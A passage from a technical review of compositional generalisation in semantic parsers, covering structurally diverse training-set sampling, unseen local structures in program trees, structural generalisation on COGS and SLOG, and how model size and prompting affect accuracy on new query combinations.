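| ATIS | Flights | Written by people | 5,037 | 1,149 | 41,536 |
| COVR | Objects in images | Generated | 100,000 | 29,141 | 4,490 |
| Overnight | 11 domains | Both kinds | 4,419 | 87 | 3,015 |
| Schema2QA | People | Generated | 1,577,860 | 139 | 3,060 |
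| SMCalFlow | Calendars and colleagues | Written by people | 106,072 | 21,082 | 208,527 |

For each dataset, they made four random splits and four template splits, using different seeds. From each split's training pool, they drew three training sets for each sampling method and size, and fine-tuned BART-base on each set, so every comparison uses 12 training sets per method. They used the test set to decide when to stop training, which can inflate all the scores. They consider this acceptable because they were comparing training sets, not models.

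Varied training sets beat random ones in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and split. On the template splits of every dataset except COVR, a varied set needed about half as many examples to reach the same accuracy. The reduction was similar on the random splits of Overnight and Schema2QA, so variety can also help when the test questions come from the same distribution as the pool.

The exception was the random split of SMCalFlow. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's imbalance, since more than a third of its templates occur only once. A third of the 21,082 templates in the table is about 7,000, and with one example each, they make up less than 7% of the examples. A sampler that gave every template equal weight would draw a third of the training set from these templates, which could hurt performance on a random test set where they are just as rare as in the full dataset.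 Training on unusual structures is more useful for a template split.

Choosing common subtrees first limits this problem but may not remove it. The conversion to trees sometimes treats free-form text in SMCalFlow programs as structure, so some of the variety the sampler finds is not structural.

Older samplers that ignored how common a structure is, including the template sampler of Oren and colleagues, often did worse than random sampling on random splits. Gupta and colleagues largely corrected this by changing these samplers to choose frequent structures first. Their new subtree sampler matched or beat the older samplers in nine of ten combinations of dataset and split. It did worse on the template split of Schema2QA, which has so few templates that balancing them directly works well.

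The sampler uses only the programs, so a developer could run it before anyone has written the questions. Gupta and colleagues suggest using it to build a first parser without any labelled data. A grammar would generate the pool of programs, each with a formulaic question that people or software could later reword.

### Varied structures and newer SQL models

The same idea has been useful for models much larger than BART. In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with a combination of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. They started with 3,000 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions about 95 databases, and added 3,500 synthetic ones. They chose each new query structure to be as different as possible from those already in the set, then compared this with adding random examples from the same source.

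| Test set | Questions | Random additions | Additions chosen for new structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 1,534 | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Spider | 2,147 | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Scientific databases | 299 | 49.8% | 53.9% |

These figures are execution accuracies. The difference on BIRD is about eight questions, too few to mean much. The gains are larger on the two collections that supplied none of the training databases, although the four-point gain on scientific databases is only about 12 questions. None of the test sets separates new query structures from familiar ones, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from new combinations.

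In *EvolSQL*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on structurally varied SQL. It outperformed a model trained on SynSQL, a synthetic collection of 2.5 million examples, while using one eighteenth as much data. The researchers also corrected faulty queries and removed near-duplicates, so structural variety may not account for the whole advantage.

Image models behave similarly. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, with the total number of images fixed, more combinations of colour and shape improved accuracy on unseen combinations, while more images of each combination did not. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also finds that training on more combinations helps.

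### Measuring how closely the pieces are tied together

Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations for why varied training sets help. Such sets contain more of the possible subtrees, especially rare ones, and they may weaken spurious correlations between subtrees. If `Filter` always appears with `Count` in training, a parser can learn to output `Count` with every `Filter`, regardless of the question.

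To measure these correlations, they use mutual information, which is the amount that the presence or absence of one subtree reveals about another. For subtrees $s_i$ and $s_j$, let $p(a,b)$ be the share of training examples in which $s_i$ has status $a$ and $s_j$ has status $b$, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. Let $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ be the corresponding shares for each subtree separately. The mutual information in bits is

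$$\text{MI}(s_i, s_j) = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Suppose two subtrees occur together in half of the examples and neither occurs in the other half. Then $p(1,1)$ and $p(0,0)$ are both 0.5, the other two shares are zero, and each subtree is present half of the time. The mutual information is

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.25} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.25} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

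Knowing whether one subtree is present is enough to know whether the other is. If the two subtrees are independent, each of the four combinations has a share of 0.25. Every fraction in the sum is then 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the subtrees share no information.

The average mutual information of a training set with $m$ distinct subtrees is

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} \text{MI}(s_i, s_j).$$

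Varied training sets had a lower average than random ones. Gupta and colleagues also ranked training sets by this average and by the accuracy of the resulting parser. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a lower average always went with a more accurate parser. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to −0.83 across COVR, Overnight and Schema2QA with 100 or 300 training examples, and from −0.56 to −0.68 on the template splits alone.

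### Weaker correlations or wider coverage?

Gupta and colleagues take these correlations as evidence that weaker ties between subtrees improve generalisation. But a training set with more rare subtrees almost automatically has lower average mutual information. If two subtrees occur together in one example out of 100 and nowhere else, they are as closely tied as possible, but their mutual information is only 0.08 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether either subtree is present, and that uncertainty is small when a subtree is nearly always absent.

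Rare subtrees can therefore lower the average without weakening any existing correlation. For example, if ten subtrees all occur in the same 50 of 100 training examples and nowhere else, the average is 1 bit. Adding a different new subtree to each of ten examples lowers the average to about a quarter of a bit, although the original ten subtrees still always occur together.

The rank correlations are also weakened by mixing random and varied training sets. For each split and size, Gupta and colleagues ranked nine sets, three random and six varied. Suppose that every varied set had a lower average and gave a better parser than every random set, for whatever reason, and that the two rankings were unrelated within each group. The expected rank correlation would still be about −0.68, well within the range they report. Comparing varied sets only with one another would be more informative. Correlations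 for SMCalFlow, where variety didn't improve the random-split score, would also help, but the study gives none for SMCalFlow or ATIS.

Wider coverage alone could explain much of the benefit. The template splits guarantee that every symbol in the test set occurs somewhere in the training pool, but a random sample of 100 examples from that pool may miss some. A test question that needs a missing symbol would then be zero-shot in Gu and colleagues' terms, and a varied sample that includes the symbol would help even if it left every correlation intact.

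A second experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that coverage matters. They used their sampler to choose the test set, without deliberately holding any structures out of training. Parsers trained on random sets did much worse on this test set than on an ordinary one. When the training sets were varied instead, this gap closed quickly as they grew, on every dataset except ATIS.

Removing a structure altogether clearly hurts performance. Cai and colleagues trained models on two sets of 3,000 BIRD examples, one random and one without any queries that use aggregation, such as counts and averages. The second set gave worse results with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, especially on questions that need aggregation. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that adding data can create the reverse problem, because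 the new examples may include the structures used in the test. When they left those structures out and kept training sets about equal in size, variety still helped.

There is also evidence that an uneven mix does harm even when nothing is missing. The cap on DROP helped without adding a template. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied uneven mixes more systematically, using small models that apply several functions in a row, such as sorting a string and then keeping its vowels. They controlled how often each function appeared in each position and skewed the training and test sets in opposite directions. Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the skew increased, not only at the extreme where some functions never appeared in certain positions during training.

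Their models had no pretraining and learned from 100,000 examples, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a parser fine-tuned on a few hundred. A comparable experiment on BART would use training sets of equal size that contain the same subtrees equally often, and change only which subtrees occur together.

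## Which missing structures make a new query hard?

A new template alone doesn't make a query hard. Fine-tuned models answer many questions with unseen templates correctly. On GeoQuery, for example, BART-large correctly answered nearly three quarters of such questions.

In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) studied why models succeed on some new combinations and fail on others. They fine-tuned the base and large versions of BART and T5 on many splits where the test programs never appear in training but all their symbols do. Depending on the dataset, all four models were right together or wrong together on 75% to 87% of the test questions, compared with the 16% to 57% expected if their errors were unrelated. Difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on the question and the training set, at least for models as similar as these.

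### Small pieces of a program tree

One of the datasets, COVR, contains generated statements and questions about images. One statement is that there are more dogs than white animals, or else that there is at least one dog. Its program is:

`or(gt(count(find(dog)), count(filter(white, find(animal)))), exists(find(dog)))`

Written as a tree, with each symbol's arguments indented below it, the program looks like this:

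```
or
  gt
    count
      find
        dog
    count
      filter
        white
        find
          animal
  exists
    find
      dog
```

A local structure is a small group of connected symbols in such a tree. The smallest have two symbols, either a parent and its child (`or` and `gt`) or two neighbouring children of one parent (`gt` and `exists`). Groups of three include a chain (`or`, `gt` and `count`) and a parent with two neighbouring children (`or` with `gt` and `exists`). The pair `or` and `count` isn't a local structure, because `gt` is between them.

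In one split, the training programs contained both `or` and `exists`, but never `exists` directly below `or`. All four models wrote the program above correctly up to the `exists` below `or`. One wrote `there` instead, and the others wrote `ists`, `eq` and `with_relation`.

### A rule for predicting failures

Bogin and colleagues propose that a program is hard if it contains a local structure that is absent from training, unless the training set has a similar one. Two structures count as similar only if they have the same shape and differ in one symbol. The more contexts those two symbols share, the more similar the structures are.

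To compare symbols $a$ and $b$, let $N_c(a)$ be the set of symbols that occur in position $c$ relative to $a$ in the training programs, where $c$ can be parent, child, left neighbour or right neighbour. For each position, the overlap is the number of symbols the two sets share, divided by the number in either. The similarity is the average overlap over the set $C$ of positions that at least one of the two symbols has filled:

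$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{|N_c(a) \cap N_c(b)|}{|N_c(a) \cup N_c(b)|}.$$

Suppose that `or` and `and` occur only at the top of training programs, so their parent sets are identical. The children of `or` are `gt` and `most`, and the children of `and` are `gt`, `most` and `exists`, so the child sets share two of three symbols. Ignoring neighbours, the similarity between `or` and `and` is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. The unseen pair of `or` and `exists` therefore closely resembles the familiar pair of `and` and `exists`, and the rule predicts that a parser will probably handle it. If `exists` never occurred below `and` either, the prediction would depend on how closely `exists` resembles the symbols that do occur below `or`.

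This condition is looser than Chang and colleagues' functional equivalence, which requires two fragments to give the same result in the contexts they share.

The score of a whole program $p$ comes from its worst piece. With $S_p$ as the program's local structures and $S_o$ as those in the training set,

$$\text{easiness}(p) = \min_{s \in S_p}\ \max_{s' \in S_o}\ \text{sim}(s, s').$$

A structure that occurs in training has similarity 1 with itself, so a program made entirely of familiar pieces scores 1.

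Bogin and colleagues compared these scores with whether most of the four models got each test question right. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a question the models got right has a higher score than one they got wrong. Guessing would give 50. In Overnight, the same programs come with either generated or human-written questions.

| Basis of the prediction | COVR | Overnight, generated | Overnight, human | Schema2QA | ATIS |
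|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures of 2 symbols | 93.3 | 84.6 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Up to 3 symbols | 93.1 | 91.0 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Up to 4 symbols | 92.1 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| 2 symbols, ignoring similarity | 85.1 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| Neighbouring symbols in the written program | 88.5 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Length of the program | 49.7 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 |

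Program length didn't help predict which queries were hard on these splits, which don't deliberately hold out long programs. Structures from the program's tree predicted difficulty better than structures from its written sequence, even though the models write programs as sequences. The best structure size varied between datasets, so anyone applying the rule to a new dataset would have to pick a size without knowing which works best there.

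The position of a model's first wrong token is more direct evidence of whether unseen pairs cause errors. When models got a program with an unseen pair wrong, their first error was at a symbol that completes such a pair in 76.5% of cases on COVR, but only 28% to 45% on the other datasets. The rule also doesn't use the question's wording, so it can't account for misleading links like the one between "how many people live in" and the table of cities. This may partly explain why it predicts less well when people wrote the questions.

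### Holding out pieces, and choosing examples that contain them

Bogin and colleagues tested whether missing structures cause the failures by choosing a parent-child pair and moving every program with that pair, or a similar one, to the test set. Average accuracy was 19.7% on COVR and 8.4% on Overnight, compared with 94.6% and 54.2% on ordinary template splits. When they left half of the similar pairs in training, accuracy was 92.6% on COVR and 38.6% on Overnight. So on COVR, having similar pairs in training prevented almost all of the drop. However, the 19.7% figure is an average over only four splits, and accuracy varied widely between them.

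The same idea gives a way to choose training examples from a large pool:

1. Pick a local structure that the training set doesn't yet contain.
2. Add a random example that contains it.
3. Repeat until the training set is full. If every structure is already covered, pick any structure.

On template splits of COVR, ATIS and Schema2QA, choosing training examples that contain uncovered structures matched or beat random sampling at almost every training size. Gupta and colleagues' later subtree sampler also selects examples with uncovered structures, but covers the most common ones first.

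### A known word or a known phrase in a new role

Lexical generalisation means using a known word in a grammatical role missing from its training examples, such as "hedgehog" as an object in COGS. A parser that can handle "The baby liked the cake" only needs to change one word in the formula to handle "The baby liked the hedgehog".

Structural generalisation puts a known type of phrase in a new role. In COGS, for example, prepositional phrases move from objects to subjects. The formula for the training sentence "Noah ate the cake on the plate" ends with:

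`eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`

The `nmod` part attaches the plate to the cake. For "The cake on the table burned", the corresponding part is:

`cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4) AND burn.theme(x_5, x_1)`

The modifier now comes before the verb, and the parser has to connect "burned" with "cake" rather than with the nearer noun, "table". It can't produce this structure by swapping words in a training formula.

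*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) compares BART-base and T5-base, both fine-tuned on COGS, with two parsers, LeAR and the AM parser, that predict a tree and compute the formula from it. The table shows average exact match in percent.

| Parser | Prepositional phrase in subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical cases |
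|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| BART, given the syntax tree | 0 | 5 | 8 | 93 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| LeAR | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| AM parser | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

They regard this as a general limitation of sequence-to-sequence models. Length can't fully explain the failure, because the sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject are no longer than those in training. The notation of the formulas can't fully explain it either, because BART and T5 also failed when they only had to label each word's part of speech. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 put the verb label third, as if the sentence began "The baby saw". Giving each word its most frequent label from training was 92% accurate on such sentences.

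To find where the models lose the structure, Yao and Koller trained small classifiers to predict who did what from the vectors of BART's pretrained encoder. When their training data included examples of the new structures, the classifiers were right on 82% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject. The encoder's vectors therefore contain this information, and they conclude that the decoder doesn't learn to use it.

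But classifiers trained on the original COGS sentences scored 0% on the same case. These classifiers have no decoder, so the result is at least as consistent with a shortage of suitable training data as with a fault in the decoder.

A simpler output also removed most of the difficulty. When T5 answered questions like "What did Noah eat?" by copying words from the sentence, it scored between 95% and 100% on all three structural cases. Yao and Koller point out that a crude rule, such as taking everything left of the verb as the subject, would be enough there. On harder questions, where the answer depended on verb tense or on whether a noun was plural, T5 scored 16% and 22%.

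Structural cases also differ greatly in difficulty. SLOG, a later extension of COGS, has 17 of them. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists T5's score as 54% when a prepositional phrase modifies an indirect object and 0.8% when it modifies a subject, though both uses are new to the model. Wei's own small parser, which learned its rules for combining words from the data, scored 100% and 0%. Wei attributes this to the training sentences, where modifiers always come after the verb, as they still do in an indirect object but not in a subject. In a later paper, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), Wei replaced the learned rules with hand-written ones that work on either side of the verb, and the score for subjects rose to 93%.

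A Transformer can, at least in principle, handle subjects that contain a prepositional phrase. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a hand-written program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a Transformer's. To handle these subjects, the program needs a rule that skips the preposition and its noun when matching a noun to the verb. This doesn't show that a Transformer would learn such a rule from training.

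### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues blame the training data instead. They define the type diversity of a phrase type as the number of constructors, or ways of building a phrase, that it has. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one noun-phrase constructor, and "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" from another. Using new words in a familiar construction doesn't add a noun-phrase constructor.

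The original COGS has only three constructors for noun phrases: simple noun phrases, names, and noun phrases with a prepositional phrase. It has about 400 nouns, each counted as a constructor of the type "noun". So a network gets hundreds of examples of how nouns can replace one another, but hardly any of how whole noun phrases can.

*ReCOGS* suggested instead that networks learn the order of formulas in COGS, where the formula for a prepositional phrase never comes first. Adding phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects raised accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from 0% to about 25%. Moisio and colleagues repeated this and got 32%. When they kept the new phrases in subjects only, accuracy fell to 0.2%, though this should have worked equally well if order were the obstacle. The new phrases seem to have helped because they appeared in both roles, which is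 evidence that subjects and objects take the same kinds of phrase.

Next they built more varied versions of COGS and trained small Transformers from scratch on each, with 12 random seeds per version. None of the training sets had a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above.

| Training sentences | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
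|---|---|
| Original kinds, enlarged to match the biggest set | 1.7% |
| "A dog eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row shows that adding more sentences of the old kinds doesn't help. Adding verb tenses doesn't introduce new ways to build a noun phrase, and the small gain from them is well within the variation between seeds.

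The last step, from 73% to 92%, is less convincing as evidence that the number of constructors matters. The invented phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", have the same form as "the dog on a deck", and their formulas differ mainly in one label. The improvement may therefore come from how closely the new phrases resemble the missing one, as Bogin and colleagues' rule would suggest.

### Does it help words and structures alike?

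For a more controlled comparison, Moisio and colleagues made 120 training sets from variants of SCAN, nearly all of about the same size, and trained networks with 14 seeds on each. They tested three held-out items:

- the verb "jump"
- "opposite", which builds a verb phrase, as in "jump opposite right"
- an invented command that takes three verb phrases and carries them out in a different order

Each item had one simple training example. The researchers varied how many other verbs, verb-phrase constructions and reordering commands the training set contained. For all three types, accuracy was about 0% to 3% when the training set had little diversity of that type and reached 60% to 90% when it had more. They conclude that structural generalisation is not significantly harder than lexical generalisation when diversity is equal.

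However, every structure in these SCAN variants is marked by its own word, so a network can learn what "opposite", for example, does to the words around it. In COGS, a prepositional phrase can begin with "in", "on" or "beside", and the network must also work out where the phrase ends and which noun the verb belongs to. The SCAN result may therefore overstate how much structures in ordinary sentences behave like words.

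Greater diversity could also lower accuracy. With 90 added verbs, adding 90 verb-phrase constructions reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, because the training set stayed the same size and so had fewer examples of each construction. With only 10 added verbs, the same change raised accuracy from 3% to 14%.

The gains on SLOG were smaller. Average accuracy on the cases they tested rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of more varied noun phrases, though changes to the notation contributed. Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects rose from nearly 0% to about 35%, but on relative clauses in subjects it rose only from 0% to 1.8%. They left out the deepest nesting in both COGS and SLOG because those formulas need variable names that never occur in training. So their results explain the failure on subjects far better than the failures on deep nesting in Yao and Koller's experiments.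 Those experiments also used larger, pretrained models.

### Why more divergence can go with higher accuracy

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on CFQ fell as the compound divergence between training and test sets rose, and took this to mean that divergence measures the main source of difficulty. But in the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence (correlations from 0.89 to 0.96).

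The two results can both be right because divergence can grow in two ways. In the earlier example, half of the training compounds were A and half B, half of the test compounds were B and half C, and the divergence was 0.5. Now add many new compounds to the training set, so that B makes up only a tenth of it. The test questions haven't changed, but the divergence rises to

$$1 - 0.1^{0.1} \times 0.5^{0.9} \approx 0.57.$$

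Higher divergence on CFQ mostly meant that the test set had more combinations missing from training, whereas in the SCAN variants it meant that the training set had more combinations missing from the test set. The added constructors are also new atoms, so they raised atom divergence, which Keysers and colleagues designed their splits to keep low. Moisio and colleagues' finding therefore limits how far one can generalise from the CFQ result, but doesn't overturn it.

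Bogin and colleagues had already found that divergence predicted accuracy less well than missing pairs did. Across 124 splits of COVR, average accuracy correlated at 0.79 with their easiness score and at 0.36 with low compound divergence. Across 50 splits of Overnight, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.60.

### Is it fair to test a structure that training never shows?

A wrong answer doesn't show a fault in the network if the training data don't determine the right one. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) turned this into a formal test in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They imagine a simple learner that is given the tree for each example and the correct value at every node. For each operation in the tree, it stores in a lookup table which output goes with which inputs. A training set is fair if this table is enough to get every test example right.

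Their small example uses logic. The symbol ¬ reverses a truth value, ε leaves it unchanged, and "A ⇒ B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The training set has four formulas:

- T ⇒ εF, which is false
- T ⇒ ¬F, which is true
- F ⇒ ¬T, which is true
- F ⇒ εT, which is true

The training formulas cover both inputs of ¬, both inputs of ε and all four pairs of inputs of ⇒. To evaluate the new formula T ⇒ ¬T, the learner looks up ¬T, which is F, and then T ⇒ F, which is also F. Without F ⇒ ¬T in training, it would have no entry for ¬T.

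A task that is fair in this sense can still be hard. On a fair task about whether one sentence follows from another, four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, even though their training included the correct intermediate answers. Two networks with the right tree built in reached 80% and 90%.

By this standard, the hedgehog test is fair, because "the hedgehog" has the same logical form as other simple noun phrases that training puts in object position. The test with a prepositional phrase in the subject is not fair, because the operation that joins a subject to a verb phrase has no entry for such a subject. Moisio and colleagues summarise an argument by Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) that this makes the test ill-posed. Part of their evidence is that pretrained language models, whose training text contains the structure, handle it without difficulty. But Yao and Koller measured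 0% for both BART and T5, which are also pretrained, so exposure to the structure is not enough for every model.

Moisio and colleagues reply that the standard is too strict. Geiger and colleagues define a property that is sufficient for fairness but elsewhere call it a minimal requirement, and a sufficient condition need not be necessary. People can also understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never seen. This comparison is less convincing for a network trained from scratch, because an adult reader has already seen many subjects containing prepositional phrases.

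Whether the test is fair also depends on what value a subject passes up the tree. If it passes its whole formula, "the cake on the table" gives the verb a new input. If it passes only the thing it refers to, the cake, the verb gets the same kind of input as from "the cake", and the test could be fair. COGS contains sentences and formulas but no values for the steps between them, so the training set alone doesn't show which description is right.

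A rule that allows prepositional phrases only in objects fits the original COGS training set as well as the general rule does. It also fits the more varied versions, yet networks trained on those reached 92%. Adding other noun phrases that appear as both subjects and objects made networks much more likely to learn the general rule, without ruling out the narrower one. Classifying training sets only as fair or unfair misses that difference.

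## Do larger or prompted models overfit less than fine-tuned ones?

Most experiments on unseen query templates used models with fewer than a billion parameters. In the early 2020s, performance on many language tasks improved steadily as models grew, so a larger parser might also have handled new combinations better. Prompting might have helped too, because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on a few hundred repetitive pairs can distort them.

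Qiu and colleagues tested both possibilities in 2022 on COGS, CFQ, GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS. They used five sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and three sizes of PaLM, a Google language model with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters. They compared three methods:

- For fine-tuning, they used every T5 and the two smaller PaLM models.
- Prompt tuning leaves the weights alone and trains only 100 vectors, which the model receives along with the question as if they were extra words. They did this with T5.
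- For in-context learning, they gave PaLM training examples that shared words with the question, as many as fitted into 1,920 tokens. That meant about 44 examples for GeoQuery but only 12 to 15 for CFQ, where the queries are long.

The table shows the exact match percentage on new combinations for the smallest and largest models tested with T5 fine-tuning, prompt tuning and prompting. The rows for CFQ, GeoQuery templates and GeoQuery TMCD each average results over three splits, and the last row averages results over training sets with 8, 16 and 32 combined requests.

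| Test | Fine-tuned, 60M | Fine-tuned, 11B | Prompt-tuned, 60M | Prompt-tuned, 11B | Prompted, 8B | Prompted, 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 88.7 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 89.5 | 32.1 | 58.8 |
| CFQ, MCD | 27.8 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| GeoQuery, templates | 82.5 | 82.5 | 68.6 | 87.7 | 30.0 | 76.6 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 68.3 | 67.6 | 55.0 | 81.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| GeoQuery, length | 40.3 | 38.5 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 57.9 |
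| SMCalFlow-CS, combined requests | 37.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 7.1 |

Making T5 about 180 times larger hardly changed its fine-tuned scores, except on CFQ. T5 stopped improving on CFQ at 3 billion parameters, although fine-tuned PaLM's score rose from 34.0% to 53.4% as it grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters.

Prompted PaLM improved with size on every test. At 540 billion parameters, it still scored below the smallest fine-tuned T5 on every test except the GeoQuery length split, where it beat all the tuned models.

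Prompt tuning improved greatly with model size. At 11 billion parameters, it beat fine-tuning of the same model by 14 points on the TMCD splits. But on SMCalFlow-CS, with 8 combined requests in training, the prompt-tuned T5-11B got 83% of the single-skill requests right and none of the combined ones.

### How firm are the flat curves?

Qiu and colleagues trained each model only once per split because repeated runs would have cost too much, so some of the variation in their results is probably due to chance. For instance, when PaLM grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, its fine-tuned score fell by 5 points on one TMCD split and rose by 15 on another.

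They also used T5-base and PaLM-8B to choose the learning rate for fine-tuning, then applied it to the other sizes. The largest models might have done better with their own settings, so the results show the effect of enlarging the model without changing anything else.

A flat curve could also mean that there was little left to improve. To check this, the researchers examined up to 20 questions per dataset that every model got wrong. They attributed about 30% of these errors on the ordinary GeoQuery split, and about 70% on single-skill SMCalFlow-CS requests, to inconsistent annotations, ambiguity or symbols missing from training. On new combinations, the shares were only about 15% for GeoQuery and 10% for SMCalFlow-CS, so the models had plenty of room to improve.

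In another test, closer to few-shot fine-tuning, they cut CFQ's training set from about 96,000 examples to 1,000, which still contained nearly every symbol in the test questions. Accuracy dropped sharply with fine-tuning on both the random and the MCD splits, but less with prompt tuning. On the random split, T5's accuracy was now far from perfect, yet it still tended to fall as the model grew. Large fine-tuned models may therefore do poorly partly because they fit many weights to few examples, a general problem that new combinations make worse.

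### Signs of copying

On GeoQuery's held-out splits, the correct program never occurs in the training set, so a model that outputs a training program is wrong and has not recombined anything. Qiu and colleagues counted these outputs and found that larger fine-tuned models were more likely to produce them. They saw no similar trend with prompt tuning or in-context learning.

For SMCalFlow-CS, they counted programs that used functions from only one of the two skills. Given the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", T5-small correctly looked up the user's team and added its members as attendees, but T5-11B created an event titled "Team Meeting" and invited nobody. A title can contain any text, so the model could include the word "team" while still writing a familiar calendar program.

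Larger models also avoided some errors. For "how long is the longest river in the m0", T5-small and T5-base wrote queries that return the river itself, while the three larger models wrote queries that correctly return its length. Larger models mostly left fewer parentheses unbalanced. But for "which states have cities named m0", T5-small wrote the correct query, while T5-11B wrote one for states located inside `m0`.

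### The trigram test

A parser can also have an output prior, a tendency to favour a piece of program because it was common in the training outputs, regardless of the question. For "what river flows through m0", the program should contain `intersection(river, traverse_2(m0))`, but the fine-tuned T5-11B produced `loc_2` ("located in") instead of `traverse_2`. The sequence "river, loc_2" occurs 51 times in the training programs, and "river, traverse_2" only 4 times. Since a river that flows through a state is also in that state, the two queries may return the same answer, but exact match counts the prediction as an error.

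The sequence is a trigram (three tokens in a row) because the comma counts as a token. In 72% of T5-11B's errors on this TMCD split, the trigram the model produced appeared more often in the training data than the correct one.

Qiu and colleagues then measured the tendency over whole programs. They built a simple language model from the training programs alone, which never sees a question. It estimates the probability of each token from the two before it:

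$$P(y_t \mid y_{t-2}, y_{t-1}) = \frac{c(y_{t-2}, y_{t-1}, y_t) + 1}{c(y_{t-2}, y_{t-1}) + V}$$

Here $c$ counts how often a sequence occurs in the training programs, and $V$ is the number of different tokens. Adding 1 keeps unseen trigrams from getting a probability of zero. Suppose "river," occurs 100 times and there are 50 different tokens. Then `loc_2` gets a probability of 52/150, or 0.35, and `traverse_2` gets 5/150, or 0.03.

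When parsers made mistakes on the template and TMCD splits, this model tended to assign higher probabilities to their wrong programs than to the correct ones. Larger prompted models showed less of this tendency, but larger fine-tuned models did not reliably do so. The trend with size was also better for prompt tuning than for fine-tuning.

The 72% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a TMCD split deliberately fills the test set with combinations that are rare in training. Almost any plausible mistake would therefore replace a rare trigram with a more common one. The comparison between methods avoids this problem because all of them were tested on the same questions. Some prompt-tuned models were less accurate than fine-tuned ones but agreed less with the trigram model, so the output prior probably caused a smaller share of their errors.

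### Why did prompted models do so badly?

Prompted PaLM's errors often had little to do with repeated templates. On CFQ, fine-tuned and prompt-tuned models mostly left conditions out, whereas prompted PaLM tended to add conditions missing from the reference. On COGS, the prompted model confused the notations for "a boy", "the boy" and "James", even with many examples of each in the prompt. That confusion alone lowered its score by 29 percentage points.

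The choice of examples also mattered. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", the most similar training request might be "Schedule a meeting with Alex", which doesn't show how to look up a manager. "Who is my manager" is less similar but more useful because it shows that lookup.

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on their development questions. For combined requests in SMCalFlow-CS, only 58% of prompts contained every token of the correct program, and PaLM-540B scored 9.5%. When they selected the examples by looking at the correct program, which a real system couldn't do, the score rose to 43.5%. On CFQ, selecting examples this way raised the score only from 8.0% to 21.7%, although nearly every prompt then contained all the necessary tokens.

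### How much accuracy do new combinations cost?

A low score can mean that a model doesn't know the notation, and this would hurt it on familiar combinations too. Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, therefore measured what share of a prompted model's accuracy disappears when the combinations are new:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{ID - OOD}{ID}$$

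They drew prompt examples and questions from either side of an existing split. $ID$, for in-distribution, is the average accuracy when both come from the same side, and $OOD$, for out-of-distribution, is the average when they come from opposite sides. Each average includes questions from both sides, so a difference in difficulty between the sides cancels out. A model that gets 60% of questions right in-distribution and 45% out-of-distribution has a relative gap of 25%.

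On GeoQuery's template split, larger models had smaller gaps in all four model families tested. On CFQ and SCAN, only Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, scored above 1%. Going from one to ten examples in the prompt reduced Codex's gap on GeoQuery and CFQ but widened it on SCAN. These prompts were more helpful than a real system's would be, because the researchers used the correct program to make sure the examples covered its tokens.

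A relative gap doesn't show how accurate a model is, so it has to be read alongside the score. The larger version of Codex got about 16% of new combinations in SCAN right and the smaller one about 2%, yet their relative gaps were similar.

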